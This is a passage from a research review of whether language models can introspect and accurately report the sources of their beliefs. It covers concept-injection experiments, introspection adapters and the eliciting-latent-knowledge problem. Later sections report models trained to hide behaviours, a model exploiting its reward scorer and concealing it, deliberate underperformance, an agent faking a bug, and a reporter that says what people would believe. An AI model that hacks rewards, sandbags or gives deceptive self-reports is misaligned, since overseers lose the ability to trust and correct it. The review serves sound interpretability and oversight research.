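In the remaining trials, the researcher asks the same question but injects nothing. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Claude denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and only then reported an injection.

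Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Claude usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it ignored the question and wrote about fruits and vegetables being good for it. When the concept was "ocean", Claude wrongly said that it detected no injected thought, even though the concept led it to add that the ocean remained calm.

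Even a successful reply may contain invented detail. Claude described one injection as a sudden awareness of constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper. The experiment confirms that Claude noticed something and named the right concept, but it can't confirm the other details in its description.

Claude also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested Claude had noticed the concept. A ledger would need reports on influences that nobody has thought to ask about.

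### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so, which would not meet this criterion.
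- Internality: the state affects the description inside the model, without passing through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose someone injects "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the injection makes that word likely.

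Concept injection tests the first three directly, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect. Being more likely to say "dust" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, so the model apparently has to take a further step. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not find the representation itself.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations, and both failed. If injections just made Claude more agreeable, it should also have said yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, but it did not. Claude might also have claimed a detection so that it could talk about the injected concept. Lindsey therefore told it that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked, and it still detected 18% of the injections.

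Grounding is the criterion closest to what a ledger requires, because an entry must change when the real cause of the belief changes. Internality matters less, because a bias that an assistant found by rereading its own answers would still be worth recording.

### Models that notice but deny it

Two follow-ups suggest that models detect more injections than they report. The first, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used Gemma3-27B, an open-weights model. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, much as it had taught it to decline harmful requests, so they edited its activations to remove a direction associated with refusal.

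In the second, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so the model had to rely on what remained from the earlier text. In one version, the model first read a document that argued language models can introspect and included the summary of Lindsey's paper.

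| Model | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after reading the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The Gemma figures are shares of replies, and the Qwen figures are the average probability that the model gives to "yes".

Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in Gemma push it to answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress these "no" features. This seems similar to how familiar names switch off the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

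A single yes-or-no direction can't fully explain how models detect injected concept vectors. If some vectors simply pointed towards "yes" and others towards "no", reversing a vector that triggers a detection should prevent it. Macar and colleagues subtracted one easily detected concept vector from another and injected the difference in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection.

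The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials appeared only after certain kinds of training. Gemma's base model, trained only to predict text, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared when the model was trained to favour the better reply in each pair.

Even with a detection rate of 63.8%, the modified Gemma would be a poor alarm for tampering. If someone tampered with the activations in one conversation in a thousand, then over a million conversations it would detect 638 of the 1,000 real cases and raise about 73,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Unmodified Gemma gave no false alarms in the experiment, but it missed nine injections in ten.

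The effect of wording is even harder to allow for. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background text on Qwen. They averaged its accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%. With a question that described the injection correctly and no background text, accuracy was 50.1%. It reached 84% when they asked a vague question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and added meaningless filler text. They point out that a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was prominent, without noticing that anyone had put it there. In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, worse than guessing.

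### An anomaly without a name

A model that detects an injected concept often can't identify it. When Macar and colleagues tested Gemma, it identified the right concept in only about two out of five detections, both before and after they removed the refusal direction.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied models' wrong guesses about which concept had been injected. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and named 13.9% correctly, while Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

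If the models had a partial view of the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Other wrong guesses tended to be words for familiar, concrete and pleasant things. When the researchers just told Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so "apple" seems to be its default answer.

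The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. "Apple" typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct answers came later, in some conditions after about 43 words. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, it detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. Qwen could apparently name many of the concepts only because the injection kept pushing it towards the word while it wrote.

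Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may really notice a change in themselves and then make up an explanation. Such a report from a model could prompt an investigation, but the model's guess should not go in the ledger's "source" column.

A model's activations can contain a concept even when the model fails to recognise it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and read from a late layer which number it was leaning towards. With one combination of question and text, this method identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". With the same combination, the model's yes-or-no answers about whether anything had happened were no better than chance.

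Some of the detections may not be real either. Lederman and Mahowald also asked their models whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, an injection made the models say yes to this question as often as to the one about themselves, which suggests that the injection just made them more likely to agree with such questions. At other layers, the models said yes clearly more often to the question about themselves, and the researchers base their case on those layers. Even there, the injections produced some strange claims. In 29% of its coherent replies at one setting, Qwen said that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

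### Altered activations or a strange prompt?

The most important criticism is that these models may detect only that something is odd. In Lindsey's test, each trial either has an injection or is completely normal, so "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A correct "yes" does not show which of the two the model has detected.

Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a third kind of trial. Instead of intervening on the activations, they began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual through ordinary text. If a model detects interventions on its activations, it should not report an injected thought in such a trial.

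Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B initially reproduced Lindsey's result. They detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms on normal trials. But they also frequently reported an injected thought when Singh and colleagues had changed only the prompt. The researchers then had the models choose between three answers: nothing unusual, a manipulation of the text or an injection. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing unusual". Gemma-3-27B also failed this version of the test.

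Singh and colleagues claim that success in the original test is not enough to show introspection. Their experiment does not show that the models they tested have no introspection, and they say that training could probably teach these models to tell the two interventions apart. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Concept injection meets the first by design, since the input text is the same with and without the injection. It may not meet the second, because a model can respond to an odd state without representing it as a state of its own. They point out that judging the mood of a film review also depends on a model's activations, but nobody calls that introspection. Even a perfect score with three answers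 would not settle whether the second condition is met, since a model might recognise some mark that injections leave behind. They therefore want evidence from the model's internals that a separate process monitors its other states.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject part of this argument in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They argue that noticing an anomaly is a form of introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the model's report depends on the internal change through an internal route and does more than translate that change directly into words.

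A ledger doesn't require resolving that dispute, but its design must account for the result with three answers, because a "source" entry should record whether a concept came from the prompt or from somewhere else. Singh and colleagues note that a system could represent its own states well and still be unable to identify their origin. Such a system would have introspection in their strong sense, but its "source" entries would still be unreliable.

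### What a report depends on

Zou and colleagues studied how models produce these reports using a task with exact answers. The model reads ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words, or at none, and the model has to give that word's label or answer "none". They examine only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own earlier text as a clue. Across several kinds of label, Qwen3-4B chose the right position 54% of the time, LLaMA-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary concepts.

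Two small groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention, control much of the answer. One group, of 32 heads, influences whether the model reports a position at all. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without an injection makes the model more likely to answer "none". The other group, of one or two heads, helps select the position. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word but redirected these heads to a second word, the second word became the most common answer. The reports were therefore accurate only when these heads attended to the word where the concept was injected.

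Locating an injection may also be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. They gave each version nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked which one had been altered. They then compared the model's answer with that of a probe trained to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the position where the answer would go.

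| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe does better even in a network whose weights are still random, so an injection leaves a trace that spreads to later words without any learning. The probe could easily read the location long before the model could answer. The injections were also four times the size of a typical activation, and success depended on the layer. When injections of the same strength were made at a slightly later layer, the released model located only 37.7% of them. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to locate a change in this way without having broader access to its own computation.

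In this task, the model learned to answer without the training on pairs of replies that Macar and colleagues found necessary. The results need not conflict, because saying which sentence changed is a different task from saying whether anything changed. They suggest that "introspection" covers several narrow skills, each of which can develop without the others.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of this research and reruns existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks they generally weaken the case for introspection, because other factors can explain much of what looks like it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine in this way. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that those models are different.

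### Does memory or the prompt govern the answer?

An injected concept is one that researchers have forced on a model. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied a conflict much closer to what a ledger is about. A model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but its prompt gives the capital as New York. The researchers asked whether the model can report how strong each belief is while it works out its answer.

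The researchers first needed a measure of strength that did not rely on the model's word. They let the model reason about the question and recorded its activations. They then inserted each activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. Writing $\psi$ for this score, the Belief Dominance of a candidate answer $b$ is the average over $n$ word positions and $L$ layers:

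$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

Suppose there are 10 positions and 20 layers, for a total of 200 activations. If 120 of them lead to Paris and 50 to New York, the scores are 0.60 and 0.25. The difference is 0.35, which is positive because more activations lead to the answer from memory than to the answer from the prompt. A negative difference would mean the reverse.

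Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" in a weaker sense than in the rest of this discussion, to mean any concept that forms in the model's activations and guides its reply, whether or not the model treats it as true.

The measure responded sensibly to changes in the prompt. For Gemma-3-27B, the median difference was 0.45 with no false claim, −0.22 when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it cited the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The measure predicted the model's final answer 90% of the time, compared with 72.8% for counting how often each candidate appeared in the written reasoning. Strengthening the losing candidate inside the model reversed the answer in 28% of cases, compared with about 5% or 6% for unrelated changes. The measure also detected influences that were not apparent from the answer. In 64% of the cases where the model kept to what it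 had learned, the false claim had still been strongly present while it reasoned.

An operator could therefore use Belief Dominance to help fill in a ledger from outside, although measuring it takes hundreds of extra runs for each word position. The claim that the model can also report it is less well supported. To test this, the researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and showed the model 30 questions with their labels. They told the model only that the labels were scores of its brain activation. The model then labeled new questions correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

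Singh and colleagues asked whether a program without access to the model's internal states could do the same. They gave a simple classifier two words from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. The classifier did not receive the rest of the prompt, so it had no information indicating that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Label to predict | Model | Classifier that sees two words |
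|---|---|---|
| Llama, strength of memory | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, strength of the claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, strength of memory | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, strength of the claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifier was at least as accurate in every case. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relies on something simple, such as how common the names are, because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably and depend less on the prompt for them. The comparison was not entirely even, because the classifier's training examples came from a pool of 450, so it probably had more to learn from than the model did with its 30. But the result shows that the labels can be guessed from the input, so a correct guess is no evidence of privileged access. The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's account also matched the participants' reports by guessing, without access to the participants' internal states.

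Two further results from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues are harder to dismiss. In 356 cases where the two models differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's. The wording of the questions alone can't explain this, since both models read the same questions. But familiarity with certain names could give a model this advantage even if it doesn't observe which answer is winning. The researchers also injected the false answer into Gemma while leaving the text unchanged, and the share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. An unrelated injection had little effect. The label therefore depends on the activations, but the researchers accept that ordinary processing of the injected concept could produce the same shift.

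They also looked for signs that a model registers the conflict itself, which a ledger would have to record. When instructed to trust the user, Llama accepted the false claim in 39% of cases with little measured conflict and 53% of cases with a lot. When instructed to trust its own knowledge, it accepted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. Llama thus followed the instruction more closely when both answers were strong, as one would expect if it used the conflict as a signal. Even if it did, that would still be some way short of being able to report that the conflict exists.

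Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models predicted quantities calculated from their own activations. Those quantities tracked whether an action described in the text was wrong, so a model could work out the answer from the text's meaning. When Singh and colleagues chose quantities that were still calculated from the activations but unrelated to the meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

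Researchers can test whether a model introspects about its knowledge of language without using injections or measured labels. Lederman and Mahowald report a 2025 finding by Song, Hu and Mahowald that some smaller models fail to introspect even about this knowledge, although language is the subject they have had the most practice with.

### From a foreign concept to the source of a belief

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to testing whether a model knows where its words come from. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked Claude about it. Claude said the word was an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended.

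Claude must have used more than the text to judge where the word had come from, because the text was the same both times. It seems to have checked whether its earlier activations fitted the word. This resembles source monitoring in people, and it can go wrong in the same way. The researchers had written the word in both cases, but Claude claimed it as its own when they altered its earlier activations to fit.

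It is harder for a model to observe where a belief about a clinic's opening hours came from. The clinic's website and the training text can both lead to the same concept in the model's activations, so even a model that could perfectly observe the presence of "Monday" would not know which source had put it there. It would need to represent that this page led to this answer, and the injection experiments test only whether a model notices a single added item. The influence of the training text is even harder to observe, because the model is not processing that text when it answers, and evidence from tools such as the Jacobian lens suggests that a model can report only what it is processing at the time.

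A direct test would use a mix of questions, some that the model can answer correctly only with a particular page in its prompt and some that it can answer correctly without one. Researchers would establish which were which beforehand, then include the page every time and ask the model whether it had needed it. The model's reports would be evidence of privileged access only if they were more accurate than those of a classifier that sees only the question and the page, and those of a second model with the same information and resources.

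## Can a model be trained to report its reasons accurately?

Training can make a model's reports about itself much more accurate, and the improvement sometimes extends to things the training did not cover. So far, this has worked for facts that researchers can measure independently, such as how much weight a model gives to ceiling height when it chooses an apartment. Nobody knows whether a model trained this way would also accurately report reasons that people cannot check, and its training scores may not be enough to answer the question.

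The main studies follow some or all of this recipe:

1. Establish by experiment what caused an answer. For instance, remove a hint from the question, ask again and see whether the answer changes.
2. Train the model to state that cause.
3. Test it on causes it has never practised reporting, because it could have memorised the ones in its training.
4. Give a different model the same training and compare. If the other model describes the first one equally well, the reports are no evidence of privileged access.

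### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an early study, trained models to predict their own behaviour rather than explain it. The models had to predict properties of the answers they would give, without writing the answers first. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models predicted their own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

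A model can predict features of its own answers without knowing anything about its reasons. If someone asks whether its answer would begin with a vowel, it can silently work out the answer and check the first letter. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also points out that the two models being compared may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and such differences could produce the advantage without any introspection.

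Models can predict themselves to some extent without being trained to do so. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that recent models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. They also trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. The model could then often identify which word it would use, although its training had not included that task. It may simply have linked each question to its word, so that any mention of the question brought up the word.

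### Preferences that nobody could guess

To test knowledge of reasons, researchers need reasons that common sense cannot supply. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made some up. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The character takes the option with the higher score:

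$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of an attribute, rescaled. Suppose Macbeth's weights include −80 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, and two condos are alike in everything else. One has high ceilings (1.0) and a medium floor area (0.5), so these two attributes contribute −80 + 15 = −65. The other has low ceilings (0.2) and little space (0.1), which gives −16 + 3 = −13. Macbeth takes the small condo with the low ceilings.

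The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character, without including the weights in the training text. They then worked out from new choices which weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state their weights. In a second round, they trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

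| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices, against the intended weights | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports, against the weights the trained model used | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained model's reports, against the weights it used | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The models could report a good deal about their new preferences before anyone trained them to do so, and training made their reports more accurate. For comparison, the highest correlation between reported and actual preferences that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about .80.

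The training also improved reports on preferences that nobody had implanted. For 100 new characters, the models relied on their own ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want from a cereal, and the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. This result is more useful but is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense is a fair guide to these preferences and the training may have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly. The experiment did not have a second model guess the same weights, which would have helped to separate these explanations from real self-knowledge.

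Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on the choices could have created two separate habits, choosing low ceilings and claiming to like them. The ledger entry would then be right, but it wouldn't depend on what drives the choice. If later training changed the choices but not the claim, the entry would be out of date and nothing would show that it was.

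### Does the report come from the same place as the choice?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, where they could look for a shared cause. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the characters' choices, never on reports. It learned to choose well long before it could report what it was doing.

| Training steps | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
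|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The researchers switched off the newly trained weights layer by layer and found that the later version depended on preference information five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for producing language to use it. A test on Qwen3-14B supports this. Ordinary training on the choices left that model unable to report them accurately, but its reports became markedly better when the researchers allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

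The 32-billion-parameter model was the only Qwen model whose reports recovered during training. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model reported accurately but did not show the same delay.

Atkinson and colleagues then tried to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair had learned the same new character and chose well, but one reported accurately and the other did not. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to the choice and how much it contributed to the report. That gives two lists of numbers, $a$ and $r$, whose similarity is

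$$\frac{a \cdot r}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. Accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. As a check, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tried the other task. They needed 8 to 12 times fewer components in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the effect.

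Of all the training studies, this one comes closest to testing whether the stated reason and the behaviour have a common cause, which is the information a ledger needs. Its method cannot yet certify a particular model, though, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A low score also doesn't prove that a report is wrong, since the model could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through an unrelated process. And a preference that is a weighted sum of five numbers is much simpler than a belief inferred from several documents.

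### Learning from interpretability experiments

The recipe's first step is expensive if researchers have to implant every cause themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of correct explanations. They trained models on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text makes a given feature active?
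- If some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" are replaced with those for "Rome is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what?
- If the hint is removed from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

The table shows how often three explainers, all explaining Qwen3-8B, got both parts of the answer right for the second and third questions.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
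|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint result is striking because models often leave such hints out of their reasoning. In only 8.6% of cases did untrained Qwen say that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. After training, the model could usually say what effect the hint had had. It may have done this by silently answering the question as if the hint were missing. That would be a good way to fill in a ledger, but it works only for causes that somebody has thought to ask about.

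The results for features suggest that "privileged access" depends on having similar internal representations, which a close relative of the model also has. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations, which they had not trained on. The score is 100 times the correlation between the activity that a description predicts and the real activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on itself, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 33.8, even with help in translating between the two models' activations. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B.

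An operator might not mind, because similarity reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B had already reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high. They also warn that a model that understands its own workings better might be better at deceiving people.

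### Confessing to learned behaviour

Training can also leave a model with habits that nobody intended. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe such habits in words. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model and remove again. The method works as follows:

1. Take one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and make hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One downplays fire risks, and another introduces mistakes only when someone asks it to fix spelling.
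2. Train a single adapter on many of these copies together, so that each one describes its own behaviour when asked.
3. Collect answers from copies held back from that stage and train the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.
4. Attach the adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and ask.

The hardest general test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to admit them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter was also tested on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. It revealed the compliance at least once in seven of them, but never mentioned the code.

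Researchers had trained a model to exploit the quirks of the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from 2 without it. It never said that it was trying to raise its score, which explained all of them, so a ledger of its admissions would have listed 16 behaviours correctly but left out the reason for each.

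False confessions are the main practical problem. On models without the trained behaviours, the adapter often reports behaviours from its own training set. In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that were not underperforming deliberately. If one model in ten were underperforming on purpose, a single such answer would raise the probability that the model giving it was doing so from 10% to about 19%. That is enough to justify investigating the model further, but not enough to record the behaviour in the ledger.

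Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Since such a small change was enough, the information must already have been easy for the model to access. They do not claim that the result is introspection in the strict sense, and they leave that question for later tests.

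### Training the words can change the behaviour

Li, the lead author of the study that used interpretability experiments, made a general case for this kind of training in a February 2026 essay. Interpretability tools have improved much, she argues, but most users will never use them. If a model could explain itself reliably, anyone could ask it follow-up questions in the chat. She also hopes that a model trained on several kinds of self-explanation could combine them to answer new questions, much as models combine other skills. She wants explanations to match behaviour, and she also wants training on explanations to bring behaviour into line with them. For example, a model trained to state that it ignores users' suggestions about a diagnosis should then ignore them.

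An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the second direction is possible. It used counterfactual reflection training, which changes what a model would say if interrupted, in the hope of also changing what it does without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, many of them in coding. They stopped each one at a random point and added a question, such as whether there were principles the model should be thinking about. They showed Claude excerpts from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of principles for its models, and had it write a reflection in response. They then removed the excerpts and trained the model only on the reflections, without any examples of better behaviour on the tasks.

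In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. In another, its instructions contained a hidden directive to mislead the user. Nobody asked it to reflect in either test. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for full deception.

| | Faked bug | Hidden directive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
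| After reflection training, with ethical words removed from the activations | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Original model, with the same words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The training added words such as "honestly" and "truth" to the part of the model's activations that the Jacobian lens reads. Removing the lens vectors for such words undid nearly all of the improvement in the first test and some of it in the second. So what a model is ready to say about a situation can affect how it reasons in that situation, even when it doesn't say it.

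For a ledger, this result is both encouraging and awkward. If the trained model now gives honesty as its reason for admitting to the faked bug, the removal experiment suggests that the reason is largely true. But the reflections described what ought to drive the model, not what had been driving it, and training made that description more accurate by changing the model. The new model's reasons therefore don't explain why the original model was not fully honest.

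Li considers the same effect a main obstacle to her proposal. Suppose experiments show that a diagnostic model followed the user's suggestion in 600 of 1,000 cases, and developers train it to admit this in those 600. If the training also makes the model more independent, and it now follows the suggestion in only 400 of them, then 200 of the admissions it was trained to make are now false. The developers can repeat the experiments during training, which is expensive, or keep the old labels and hope that the behaviour doesn't change much.

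One way to avoid this problem is to explain a frozen copy of the model. Li and colleagues left the model under study unchanged and trained a second copy to explain it, and an introspection adapter can be detached after the report. The labels then stay correct, but the model that answers the user is not quite the same as the model that explains the answer, so the operator has to keep the two matched whenever either changes.

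Li adds that many explanations are too easy to be worth training on. In "Paris is the capital of", everyone knows that "Paris" matters more than "the", so a model can score well on examples like this just by knowing about language in general.

### The reporter that says what people would believe

The most serious objection to training for honest reports predates these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after any plan of action, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good. Some plans tamper with the camera, making the video look good even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter,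 to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people are sure of the answer.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out, from the plan and the video alone, what a person who saw them would conclude. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases.

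| Situation | Cases in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and the video shows it | 800 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The diamond is gone, and the video shows that | 200 | "No" | "No" |
| The diamond is gone, but the video shows it in place | 0 | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get all 1,000 cases right, so their training error gives no reason to prefer either. They disagree only in the last row, the one that matters. If clever tampering had fooled the people who label the cases in 10 of the 1,000, training would favour the simulator, because it would repeat their mistakes and still score 1,000, while the translator would score 990.

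The same thing can happen with reasons. If people reward an assistant for explanations they find convincing, they will tend to reward "the clinic's website says so" whether or not the website affected the answer. The main strength of the recipe is that it uses labels from experiments, which are much better than labels from human judgement. But a model trained on them learns to predict what the experiment would find, which can differ from the real reason when two causes would each have been enough for the answer.

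### Replies to the objection

The most natural reply is that honest translation may be easier to learn, because reading off what the predictor has already inferred could take less computation than modelling a human observer. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they reject it as a solution because they treat a training method as a failure if they can describe any possible system on which it would go wrong, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that a reporter might turn out to be a human simulator, not that it usually would.

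More cameras and more careful labellers would move some cases from the last row of the table to the second. But a capable enough system might still find plans that fool the labellers even with the extra cameras, and a reporter that simulates those labellers would fit the new training data just as well.

Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or respond to changes in the predictor's state. The simulator ignores everything in the predictor except the plan and the video, so its answers should vary less than the other reporter's. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this proposal and describes a way to cheat. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of a fake diamond at 5%, the reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness and answer "fake" in one case out of 20. Its answers then vary with the state, as the reward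 requires, but are unrelated to which diamonds are fake.

Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of components suggests a more promising check, although they did not design it for this purpose. A direct translator should rely on the same components that the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond, while a human simulator should not. The check would also have to rule out reporters like the dice-rolling one, which draws on the predictor's internal state too. So far the method can separate groups of small, specially built models, but not an individual honest reporter from an individual simulator.

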